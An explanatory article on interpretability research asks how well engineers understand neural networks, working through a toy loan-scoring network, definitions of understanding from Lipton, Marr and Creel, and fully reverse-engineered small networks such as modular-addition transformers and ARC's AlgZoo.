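# Do humans understand how AI systems decide? What interpretability research shows

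## What do engineers know about a neural network they have trained?

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to explain how neural networks turn inputs into outputs. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that an automatic procedure adjusts during training. Programmers write this procedure, but they do not write the rules that the finished network follows. Neural networks play chess, read medical scans and answer questions in ordinary language. Lenders, hospitals, employers and armed forces use them, or consider using them, for decisions about people. The engineers who build these networks can inspect every number inside them, but many say they do not understand how the networks reach their answers.

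### A rule and a network

Suppose a bank writes a rule by hand that refuses a loan if the applicant's monthly debt payments exceed 35% of monthly income. An applicant who earns 3,000 a month and pays 1,200 on existing debts is at 40%, so the bank refuses. Anyone who knows the rule can explain the refusal, predict the decision for the next applicant, or argue that 35% is the wrong limit.

Now suppose that the bank trains a network on its records of past loans instead. The engineers choose the architecture, meaning the number of units (called neurons) and the connections between them. In a very small version the network takes three inputs: income in thousands (x₁), debt payments in thousands (x₂) and years in the current job (x₃). Two neurons each multiply the inputs by fixed numbers and add up the results, and each passes on zero if the total is negative:

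h₁ = max(0, −0.5x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.1)

h₂ = max(0, 0.4x₁ − x₂ + 0.3x₃ − 0.2)

A last unit combines h₁ and h₂ into a score, s = 1.5h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.3, and the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score into an estimated probability that the applicant will default. For the same applicant, with two years in the job, h₁ is 1.0 and h₂ is 0.4, which gives a score of 0.4 and an estimated risk of about 60%. If the bank refuses everyone above 50%, it refuses this applicant too.

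The numbers in these formulas (−0.5, 2, 0.1 and the rest) are the network's parameters, often called weights, and are the same for every applicant. The values h₁ and h₂ are activations, which the network recomputes for each input. Neurons that compute in parallel form a layer, and larger networks pass their activations through many layers before producing an answer.

The parameters start out random, and training adjusts them. For each old application, the training procedure compares the network's estimate with what happened and moves every parameter a little in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Each weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L measures the error and η is a small step size. If the applicant above had repaid the loan, then with a step size of 0.01 and the usual error measure for yes-or-no outcomes, the weight of 1.5 would fall to 1.494. The other weights would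 shift too, and the next record would shift them all again. After many thousands of records, the errors stop shrinking and the engineers end the training. Nobody picked the final values, and the only reason anyone can give for them is that they made the errors small.

With two neurons, a person can still guess what the network is doing. The first activation rises when debts are heavy relative to income, and the second rises when the applicant has money to spare and steady work. A large language model is a neural network with billions of parameters. Engineers train it to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions or solve tasks. Most such models use a design called the transformer. Each word or piece of a word enters as a long list of numbers, the layers transform these lists one after another, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. The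 individual steps are barely more difficult than those in the loan example, but there are far too many for anyone to guess each neuron's role by reading the weights.

Engineers who have trained a neural network know its code, its architecture and the exact value of every parameter. They can also run any input again and record each multiplication. But they lack a description of what the parameters jointly compute. Without one, they can fully explain why the network gave one output and not another only by replaying the arithmetic. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, likes to say that these systems are "grown more than they are built".

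If the bank's hand-written rule penalised certain postcodes, a reader would find the line that did it. In a network, a postcode can affect the decision through thousands of weights, in combination with everything else about the applicant. An engineer can change the postcode and run the application again, but she learns much less about the cases she hasn't tried than about those she has. Companies test large language models in much the same way. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes how they set a task and watch what the model does.

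Nothing happens inside the machine except arithmetic, but the arithmetic is an explanation at the wrong level, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book against building superhuman AI. Someone who asks how a car's differential lets two wheels turn at different speeds wants to hear about gears, and an answer in terms of quantum fields would be correct but useless. Engineers could explain older software at the useful level. Those who built Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, could say what each number in the program meant and roughly how changing it would affect play, because they had put it there for a purpose.

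### Looking for the gears

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to supply this missing level by explaining a network's behaviour through the computations inside it. It uses a handful of basic ideas, most of which can be explained using the loan network.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a chosen fact from a network's activations. For example, they could train one to tell from the loan network's activations whether an applicant is self-employed, though the application never states it. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers built many probes for language networks and found that they could recover facts such as a sentence's length or a word's grammatical category. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it, and Barez and colleagues warn that researchers still need to be careful about what they conclude from presence alone.

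Researchers use interventions to test whether a network uses the information in its activations. They change, swap or delete activations and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. If the second neuron in the loan network, h₂, carries the evidence in an applicant's favour, setting it to zero should raise the estimated risk. The risk rises from 60% to 77%, as the explanation predicts. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, intervened on a small language model that had answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. They suppressed activations associated with dates and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9, and the model then answered correctly.

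A feature is a pattern of activations that stands for something a person can name, such as a wheel in a photograph. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) recounts an early example from networks that classify images. A neuron that responds to cars takes input from neurons that respond to wheels, checks whether the wheels are in the lower part of the object, and combines this with other visual signals.

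Most features do not have a neuron of their own. If they did, the work would be laborious but straightforward. When Amodei and his colleagues at Anthropic, which he heads, began to examine language models in 2021, they found some neurons with a clear meaning, but the great majority responded to a mix of unrelated words and concepts. This is probably because a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if concepts share neurons.

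Two neurons are enough to show how this sharing works. Suppose a network has to represent the concepts of dogs, tax law and the colour red. It can give each concept a pair of activations, (1, 0) for dogs, (−0.5, 0.87) for tax law and (−0.5, −0.87) for red, which are three directions spaced evenly around a circle. A later layer checks for a concept by multiplying the current activations by that concept's pair and adding the results. When a text is about tax law alone, the check gives 1 for tax law and −0.5 for each of the others, and the later layer can treat anything negative as absent. The network can therefore distinguish all three concepts using two neurons, and the first neuron helps represent every one of them. However, concepts that occur together interfere with each other. If all three occur at once, their pairs add up to zero and the network loses all the information, so the arrangement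 works only when the concepts seldom occur together. Most concepts seldom do, and a layer with thousands of neurons has room for an enormous number of directions that overlap only slightly.

Researchers call this superposition. Amodei presents it as his team's finding, while Barez and colleagues more cautiously class it among the field's core hypotheses. Either way, a person who studies neurons one at a time will mostly find mixtures of concepts. To separate them, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Amodei reports that Anthropic used this method to find more than 30 million features in one mid-sized commercial model. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

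### Who says that the problem is solved

A "black box" is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe without knowing what goes on in between. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the President of the United States, and later the UK Parliament, that neural networks were no longer black boxes because "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue." The firm was arguing that open-source models are safe, and it did not specify which advancements it meant. The statement's signatories included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen.

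Interpretability researchers rejected the claim at once, and it is now hard to find anyone who defends it. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote that almost any machine learning researcher should have known it was false. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who did early work on sparse autoencoders, said in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work." This history comes from If Anyone Builds It, whose authors want AI development to stop and so have a strong reason to make the claim look bad. But the most damaging evidence in it comes from people who had backed the claim. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had repeated the claim at a US Senate forum, conceded under questioning that it was not true. Carmack said that he had not proofread the text and that it was "clearly incorrect".

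Amodei's April 2025 essay is the best-known statement of the opposite view from inside the industry. He writes that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows "at a specific or precise level" why it picks certain words or why it sometimes makes a mistake. He considers it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to remain ignorant of systems that will be central to the economy and national security, and he expected very powerful ones as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore set a goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

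That goal is not a promise of understanding, although people often quote it as one. A method could flag most faults in a model without explaining its ordinary answers, just as a scan can reveal a tumour to a doctor who has no theory of how the patient thinks. The goal is also separate from Amodei's forecast in the same essay, where he says he would bet strongly on a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. He has a commercial interest in the subject, since he writes that Anthropic will try to sell models in industries that especially value explanations.

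VandeHei and Allen reported in September 2026 that every leading AI developer now has a team trying to work out what its own models are doing. They quote Evan Hubinger, who leads model stress-testing at Anthropic, as saying that "alignment auditing is starting to get really hard". Alignment auditing means checking whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended, and Hubinger says it will need new techniques, such as interpretability, to keep up.

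The survey by Barez and colleagues, dated November 2026, has 27 authors from universities and companies, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. In the introduction, they write of AI models that "we do not understand how they work". They call the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it the "interpretability gap", and they think it may widen as models grow. In the abstract, they make a different, weaker claim that people build these systems "without fully understanding how they work", which is much easier to defend.

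The wider research community was not optimistic either. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a question about whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the "true reasons" for a system's choice. This meant that the AI would explain its internal decision-making process correctly and in terms humans can understand, whether or not the choice itself was right. Of the 912 researchers who answered, only 20% thought this was more likely than not, and the median answer was "unlikely", meaning a 10% to 40% chance. A related question asked whether at least some leading systems in 2043 could be trusted to explain their actions accurately, and the median answer was an even chance.

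These figures measure expectations about what a system will be able to tell its users, not what a specialist with full access can work out. They are also three years old. AI Impacts published a further edition in September 2026, based on answers that 1,580 researchers gave in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of that edition, gives results on timelines, risks and the pace of development but none on this question. Researchers at the leading companies are best placed to look inside the largest models, but the article reports a caution from the survey's authors that their sample probably under-represents this group. These researchers now publish less at the conferences and in the journals from which AI Impacts drew its names.

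### Looking inside and finishing the job

Some people who accept all of this still dislike the phrase "black box". One is James Henry, a self-described armchair researcher and the author of *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (2026). He was responding to the physicist Barak Shoshany, who had asked the audience at a university event which group fully understands modern AI, and answered that the systems are black boxes and nobody does. Henry agrees that nobody does, but argues that the answer confuses being unable to look inside a model with not yet fully understanding what is there. People who use a model over the internet can't look inside, because they only send and receive text. But anyone who has the weights can read the internal state layer by layer, and can switch off part of it and observe the effect far more cleanly than a neuroscientist can with a living brain. Henry regards the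 incomplete understanding as normal for a young science.

He is right about the distinction, and it refutes the idea that neural networks are opaque in principle. But when a bank rents a language model from a company that keeps the weights private, neither the bank nor an applicant it turns down can inspect those weights, even if the obstacle is not technical.

Henry compares neural networks to the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of its 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does, yet nobody calls the worm a black box. The comparison is a fair argument against the term "black box", but it is less encouraging about how long the work might take, because biologists have studied the worm for some forty years and its nervous system is minute next to a large language model. Researchers on neural networks do have one great advantage,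 because they can record every activation exactly and repeat any experiment at will. Yudkowsky and Soares take this access as a sign of how hard the problem is, because they judge that neuroscientists, who have no such access to the brain, still know more about it than AI researchers know about their networks.

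## What would count as understanding how a system decides?

Henry agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about most of the facts. He disagrees with them partly about how much explanation counts as understanding, which researchers have never settled. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and he argued that anyone who makes such a claim should first define the term. He found that people who called a model transparent could mean at least three different things.

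In the strictest sense, understanding a model means being able to take in the whole of it at once. In practice, a person must be able to work through every calculation from input to output in a reasonable time. Lipton calls this simulatability. The loan network meets this standard because it has only about a dozen parameters and a person can do its arithmetic by hand. A language model with 10 billion parameters performs roughly 10 billion multiplications to choose each piece of a word, and a person who did one every second would need more than 300 years. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is vague, but says the ambiguity covers only a few orders of magnitude. By this standard, a model's size matters more than its type, so a very long list of hand-written rules can be less transparent than a small neural network.

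Decomposability requires every input, parameter and calculation to have a meaning that someone can put into words. The bank's 35% limit has such a meaning. In the loan network, h₁ roughly measures how heavy an applicant's debts are, but no banker could say what the 0.1 in its formula stands for. Even weights that look meaningful can mislead. Lipton notes that a model may link flu vaccination with either a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether its inputs also show who is old or has a weak immune system.

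Lipton's last meaning, algorithmic transparency, concerns the learning procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, will always arrive at the same solution. Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody could give such a guarantee for deep neural networks. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) follows Lipton's scheme but uses the term to mean the openness of the calculation from input to output. Read literally, that definition would include any network with published weights, however hard it is to understand.

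People are not transparent in any of these senses. They explain their decisions in words afterwards, and Lipton notes that the process that produces the explanation may be separate from the one that produced the decision.

### Goals, procedures and parts

The vision scientist David Marr divided the question differently in his book *Vision* (1982). He argued that completely understanding any information-processing device requires an account at three levels, which he explained using a supermarket cash register.

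The top level covers what the device computes and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, returning an item should cancel its price, and neither reordering the goods nor splitting them into two piles should change the total. These conditions define addition. The middle level is the procedure, including how the device represents numbers. With ordinary decimal numerals, it can add the rightmost digits first and carry. With Roman numerals, it would need another method. The bottom level is the physical machinery, such as cogs or transistors. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as a machine built from either. The levels constrain one another only loosely, so someone can know that a machine adds without knowing how, or know all its wiring without knowing what it is for.

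Engineers fail to predict many of a language model's abilities from its training objective, training data and architecture. Yet when Keller and Eisenmann (2026) apply this scheme to language models in *Understanding Large Language Models*, they find that engineers seem, at first sight, to understand the models at all three levels. Engineers know how the chips work, know the sequence of matrix multiplications that turns text into more text, and chose the training objective themselves.

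The gap is mostly at the middle level, where engineers lack an account of what the model represents when it adds two numbers and what it does with those representations. Knowing that the model multiplies matrices doesn't provide this account, because the procedure is the same whether the model is translating a poem or adding two numbers, much as every program on an ordinary computer consists of fetching instructions and carrying them out. The top level is also less well understood than it seems. Developers set the objective of predicting text, but that objective does not specify which smaller problems the network learned to solve along the way.

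The philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, draws on Marr's levels to distinguish three kinds of knowledge about a computer program: which algorithm it follows (functional transparency), how the code carries out that algorithm (structural transparency), and what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data (run transparency). She shows that people can have any of these without the others. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, calculated the same function with two standard software packages and discovered coding errors that their field had not noticed. They had known the algorithm but not everything the code did. Run transparency matters for telescopes that hang from high-altitude balloons, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data, a fault that no one could find by reading the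 program.

Neural networks usually present the opposite problem. Creel observes that even with a full record of a run, an engineer may not know why the network classified a photograph correctly or how much each neuron contributed. She also criticizes Lipton's idea of stepping through the calculations, because following one path from an input to an output may reveal little about the rest of the system. In an extreme case, the only path a person can follow might be one that immediately ends in an error message.

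### Knowing the recipe

If the trained network is so hard to describe, perhaps people should try to understand how it came about instead. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students learn to read such code and can use it to build new systems. Lillicrap and Kording therefore propose that, at least for now, people understand networks best through their architecture, objective and learning rule.

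Lillicrap and Kording's reason is that a short description of the finished network may not exist. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows just three rules will never lose. Nobody knows how many rules perfect Go would require, and any short list would leave much still to learn. When they wrote, researchers also could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the compressed versions made no sense to a human reader. Lillicrap and Kording trace the difficulty to the world itself. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. No general principle implies these facts, so a system that uses them has to store them.

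Marr was more hopeful about finding a useful description above the level of the parts. His example was gas in a bottle, which physicists describe by its temperature and pressure, ignoring the individual particles. Lillicrap and Kording reply that this works because the particles are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas every cell in a brain may be unique and carry effects from the animal's whole life. They think trained networks are like brains in the relevant way, because both store what they have learned in a vast number of separate connections. They do not claim to have proved that understanding is impossible. Their argument counts mainly against a short account of everything a network does, so a short account of one narrow behaviour could exist even if they are right.

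Knowing the recipe lets engineers reproduce a network, alter it and often improve it, but it doesn't tell them how the network reaches a particular decision. The bank's training recipe is the same for every applicant, so it cannot explain why the network refused one and accepted another. The same recipe applied to different loan records would produce different weights, and perhaps the opposite answer for the same person. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge that they cannot say how a trained network tells a cat from a dog or chooses one Go move over another. They also suggest that a programmer with a good description of the finished network could write a powerful network directly, without any training.

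### A chip that engineers already understand

Explaining the trained network requires studying its parts, but it is hard to tell whether such a study has succeeded when nobody knows the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by studying a machine that engineers already understood completely. They ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* on a simulation of an early Atari games console's processor, which has 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches). The simulation gave them the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. They then analysed the chip with the standard methods of neuroscience.

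Neuroscientists often look for cells whose activity rises or falls with something in the outside world. Jonas and Kording did the same with transistors and found a few whose switching varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. They knew from the chip's design that these transistors had no direct role in setting the brightness, and suspected that the switching and the brightness both changed from one stage of the game to another. An observer who didn't know the design might conclude that the transistors help to set the brightness.

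Another common method is to damage one part at a time and see which abilities disappear. The study forced each transistor in turn to stay on, then checked whether each game could still start and draw its first picture. About 45% of the transistors made no difference to any game, while 1,560 stopped all three. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. Even the transistors that stopped only *Donkey Kong* have no function specific to that game. They belong to simple units such as adders, which add two binary digits and a carried digit, and a game fails if it needs an adder that no longer works. The experiment identified parts that the games needed but revealed almost nothing about what those parts did.

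Other methods also found real patterns. An analysis of the wiring sorted transistors into apparent types, although the chip has only one physical type. A statistical method for detecting influence between regions got some connections right and missed others. Condensing the activity of all the transistors into six underlying signals produced some that matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Even together, these results did not provide the account that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, sends numbers to the arithmetic unit and stores the result.

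As Jonas and Kording say, a chip is a poor model of a brain in many ways. It is also a poor model of a neural network, because the rules of *Donkey Kong* are in the game's program and not in the processor, whereas a trained network has no separate program and stores what it has learned in its weights. The experiment was also limited because the simulated games only started up and nobody played them. Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more from the damage tests if they could have made the chip repeat one operation, and that they could have looked for adders if they had started with the idea that a computer might contain some. Researchers who study neural networks can choose inputs that isolate one task, and they can propose a procedure in advance and check for it. But they should expect to find striking patterns in any complicated machine, and a pattern explains the machine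 only if it helps describe what the machine does with its inputs.

### Five tests

Researchers who look inside networks have not agreed on their own standard for understanding. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the field as "pre-paradigmatic", with many intriguing results and little consensus on an overall framework. The work above suggests five questions to ask of any claim to understand how a system decides, though none of it presents them as a list. The choice and order of the questions are this reference's own.

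1. **Presence:** what information do the system's internal states contain?
2. **Use:** does the system rely on that information to produce its output?
3. **Procedure:** by what steps does it get from the information to the output?
4. **Coverage:** how much of the system's behaviour does the account explain?
5. **Prediction:** does the account correctly predict cases that nobody has tried yet?

An old-fashioned thermostat passes all five. Suppose an investigator who has never seen one opens the cover and finds a curved metal strip beside an electrical contact. She measures the curve at several temperatures and finds she can read the temperature from the curve alone, so the information is present. To test whether the thermostat uses it, she cools only the strip while keeping the room warm, and the heater comes on.

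She then works out the procedure. The strip consists of two metals that shrink by different amounts in the cold, so it bends as it cools. At 19 degrees it touches the contact, which completes a circuit and starts the heater. A small magnet holds it there until the room reaches 21 degrees. The strip then bends back strongly enough to break free, which stops the heater.

For coverage, she compares her account with 1,000 readings from the past year, 300 of them taken between 19 and 21 degrees. Her account fits all 1,000. If she had overlooked the magnet and assumed that the heater runs whenever the temperature is below 20 degrees, she would have been wrong about half of those 300 and right about 850 readings overall. Finally, she predicts two things she has never seen the thermostat do, and her tests confirm both. A candle under it keeps the heater off even in a freezing room, and without the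 magnet the heater switches on and off rapidly around a single temperature.

Passing one test does not guarantee passing the next. The thermostat's plastic cover swells slightly in the warmth, so an investigator could read the temperature from it, but cooling the cover alone does nothing to the heater. The transistors that seemed to track brightness were misleading in the same way. Cooling the strip shows that the thermostat relies on it, but does not reveal the two metals or the magnet. Similarly, the damage tests found transistors that a game needed but did not reveal the adders. Someone who has correctly worked out one adder still knows very little about the rest of the chip. An account can also fit every past record and still be wrong about what happens next. If the heater ran from six to nine every morning last winter, "on at six, off at nine" would match the whole winter's records but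 fail in the first warm week of spring.

Success at prediction also doesn't prove that someone has passed the earlier tests. After years of living with the heater, a tenant may predict very well what it will do without having opened the cover or knowing how it works. Barez and colleagues warn that two networks can give identical answers while computing them in very different ways, one by a sound method and the other by a shortcut that will fail when conditions change.

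Their survey has its own five criteria for judging interpretability methods, which overlap with these tests. The criteria cover whether the parts a method identifies are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, and how much of the behaviour those parts explain. The survey also proposes measuring whether an explanation helps people predict a model's answers. If people predict 60% of the answers correctly without an explanation and 80% with it, the explanation improves their accuracy by 20 percentage points. One criterion, stability, has no counterpart among the five tests. It means that a method should find much the same thing when researchers rerun it from a different random starting point.

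Most of these tests allow partial success, so understanding comes in degrees. The investigator who overlooked the magnet understood the thermostat fairly well. She would have understood it better if she had noticed the magnet. She could also have studied why the two metals shrink differently, though few people would say she needed to. The Alignment Research Center has proposed a numerical definition of full understanding.

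How much understanding is enough depends on what people want to do with the system. Whether they need to understand it at all before relying on it is a separate dispute. Lipton describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma, who had died less often in the hospital records because doctors had treated them more aggressively. Someone who knew only that the predictions matched the records might have used the model to decide who needed urgent care, and patients with asthma would then have lost the treatment that had lowered their risk.

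## Has any neural network been fully understood?

The strongest candidates are small networks that researchers trained on mathematical problems whose solutions they already knew. The best-studied problem is modular addition, or adding on a clock face. On an ordinary clock, 10 plus 3 makes 1, because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums.

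The network quickly learned the training sums but did badly on the rest, as if it had memorised a table of answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get almost all the others right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. A memorised table could not have supplied those answers, so the network must have learned a general method. Nanda and colleagues worked out that method from the network's weights and activations.

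### Addition by rotation

The network represents each number as an angle. The number a has the angle wa, with w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number that sets how many times the full run of 113 numbers goes round the circle. The activations hold this angle as a pair of values, cos(wa) and sin(wa). Later parts of the network combine the pairs for a and b according to two identities from school trigonometry:

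cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The results describe the angle of a + b. Angles repeat after a full turn, so the count returns to 0 after 112 without an extra step. The network then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest, at 1, when c is correct.

A single value of k would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is eight too high scores 0.998. The network uses five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and that wrong answer scores about 1.4.

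Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. The five-part formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. A simple formula using one of the five frequencies explained more than 85% of the variation in 433 of the network's 512 neurons. When the team replaced those neurons' activations with the formula's values, accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the error much larger, while removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70%.

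Their account also showed that the rotation method took shape between roughly the 1,400th and 9,400th training passes, while the network was still failing on new sums, so nobody could have detected it from the network's answers. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers. The team could not predict when the improvement would happen.

The abstract says that the team "fully reverse engineer" the method. That is a reasonable description of the procedure, although 79 neurons fit the formula less well. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) makes the stronger claim of "complete interpretability" for a network so simple that its weights can be calculated directly from a formula. Even there, the trained weights were somewhat noisier than the calculated ones.

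### The same circle with a different method

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, repeated the exercise with 59 numbers and two slightly different networks. One was a standard transformer. In the other, they disabled most of the attention mechanism, which controls how much each piece of the input affects the others. Both networks arranged the numbers in circles, but only the standard one added angles as Nanda's network had.

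The second network used the position of the midpoint between the two points on the circle to find the answer. On a twelve-hour clock, 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 5 and 8 all add up to 1, and the midpoints of all three pairs lie on the same line through the centre. Every other answer has its own line. Zhong and colleagues call this method the Pizza, because it in effect finds which slice contains the midpoint. They call the earlier method the Clock.

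The Pizza method has a weakness that the Clock method lacks. On the twelve-hour clock, 1 and 7 add up to 8, while 2 and 8 add up to 10. But the numbers in each pair sit on opposite sides of the circle, so both midpoints fall at the centre and the method cannot distinguish them. The score for the right answer should therefore shrink as two numbers approach opposite sides. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the second network but not in the first. When they restricted the second network to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. One circle alone gave the right answer only 33% of the time, but three together reached 91%, because each is weak on different pairs of numbers.

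The second network also contained circles but used a different method, the Pizza, so anyone who knew of the Clock could easily have assumed that it used the Clock too. Other networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel, or used more complicated procedures without circles.

How different the methods are depends partly on how abstractly they are described. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract procedure that underlies them. The trigonometric method also appears in very different networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports it in one that gives its answers by generating images.

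### Three explanations of one network

Modular addition is an example of what mathematicians call a group, a set whose members can be combined in pairs according to certain rules. The 120 ways of reordering five objects also form a group, in which two reorderings are combined by doing one after the other. Researchers have trained small networks to work out the resulting reordering, and have explained the trained networks in three different ways.

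Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network represents each reordering as a matrix (a grid of numbers) and multiplies the two matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up and reached a different explanation. In their account, a typical neuron adds one value for the first reordering to another for the second, and the two cancel out exactly when the combined reordering puts a particular object in a particular position. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pairing of object and position, are enough to identify any reordering. Stander and colleagues also claimed a complete explanation, but they wrote that even here it was "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

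*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not shown how neurons that only add their inputs and set negative totals to zero could multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues had left many of the neurons' values unexplained, and some choices of those values would make a network perform badly.

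Wu and colleagues proposed an explanation that covers both sets of observations, and tested it by trying to turn it into a mathematical proof. They built an idealised version of each network that follows the explanation exactly. They then calculated the right answer's lead over the other answers in that version, and the maximum amount by which the real network's scores could differ. Whenever the lead is larger than that maximum, the real network must also be right. The real network's accuracy is therefore at least the share of inputs for which this holds.

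Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. For 45 of them, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, and it ran about three times as fast as checking every input. For roughly half, it guaranteed nothing. Many of these did not match the explanation; some, for example, lacked neurons it required. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks.

The explanation by Stander and colleagues gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. They had supported it with interventions, but when Wu and colleagues ran the same interventions on a network for which the explanation could not be correct, the results still seemed to support it. The interventions could have refuted the explanation, but their results were only weak evidence for it.

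### ARC's definition of an explanation

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a collection of tiny networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The accompanying post, *AlgZoo*, argues that researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones. The largest network that ARC believes it "more-or-less" fully understands has 32 parameters.

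ARC defines an explanation of a network as an estimate of its performance, derived from the network's structure rather than from running it. Strictly, the estimate is of the error that training reduces, but ARC mostly works with accuracy. If a network has to pick one of ten numbers, an estimate of 10% accuracy made before looking at any weights already counts as an explanation, though a very crude one.

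ARC judges the quality of an estimate in two ways. One is to compare it with random sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the right answers. With the same amount of computing, a good explanation should give an estimate at least as close to the true accuracy as sampling does.

The other way, called surprise accounting, is ARC's test for full understanding. It measures surprise in bits: correctly calling one coin toss is one bit of surprise, and calling ten in a row is ten bits. The researcher adds up the surprise of every coincidence that the explanation relies on, plus any surprise that remains about the network's actual accuracy. ARC considers the network fully understood only if this total is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network during training. If the explanation relies on more coincidences than training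 could have produced, it probably leaves out a pattern that connects them.

### A network that fits on a page

ARC's main examples read a list of numbers one at a time and then pick the position of the second-largest. With two numbers, that is the position of the smaller one. ARC built a perfect network for this case by hand. It has two neurons, p and q, which start at zero and change as follows whenever the network reads a number x:

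new p = max(0, −p + q + x)

new q = max(0, p − q − x)

At the end, the score for the first position is p − q and the score for the second is q − p, and the network outputs the position with the higher score.

Suppose the input is 3 followed by 1. After the 3, p is 3 and q is max(0, −3) = 0. After the 1, p is max(0, −3 + 0 + 1) = 0 and q is max(0, 3 − 0 − 1) = 2. The scores are −2 for the first position and 2 for the second, so the network correctly picks the second position, where the 1 is.

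A short argument covers every other pair. After the network reads the first number, p − q equals that number, whether it is positive or negative. After the second, p is therefore the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, and q is the amount by which it falls short. One of them is always zero, and the other produces the right answer. This proves, without running the network, that it is right whenever the two numbers differ.

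The trained version has 10 parameters with the same pattern of signs but less tidy values, and it makes about one mistake in 13,000. ARC divided the possible inputs into six regions. In four of them, the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the network multiplies two numbers by factors that differ by about 1 part in 2,048, then subtracts one result from the other. From this difference, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Random sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to estimate the rate as precisely.

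Of the roughly 40 bits of surprise, 14 come from checking the signs and rough sizes of the parameters, 4 from checking which multiplier is larger in four regions, and 11 from each of the two close matches. ARC thinks the total plausibly equals the amount of optimisation that went into the network, so it is "relatively comfortable" claiming full understanding.

The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this method soon stops working. The 32-parameter network takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. To explain it, ARC had to use approximate symmetries to handle many cases at once. The resulting estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling, but ARC is less sure that it amounts to full understanding.

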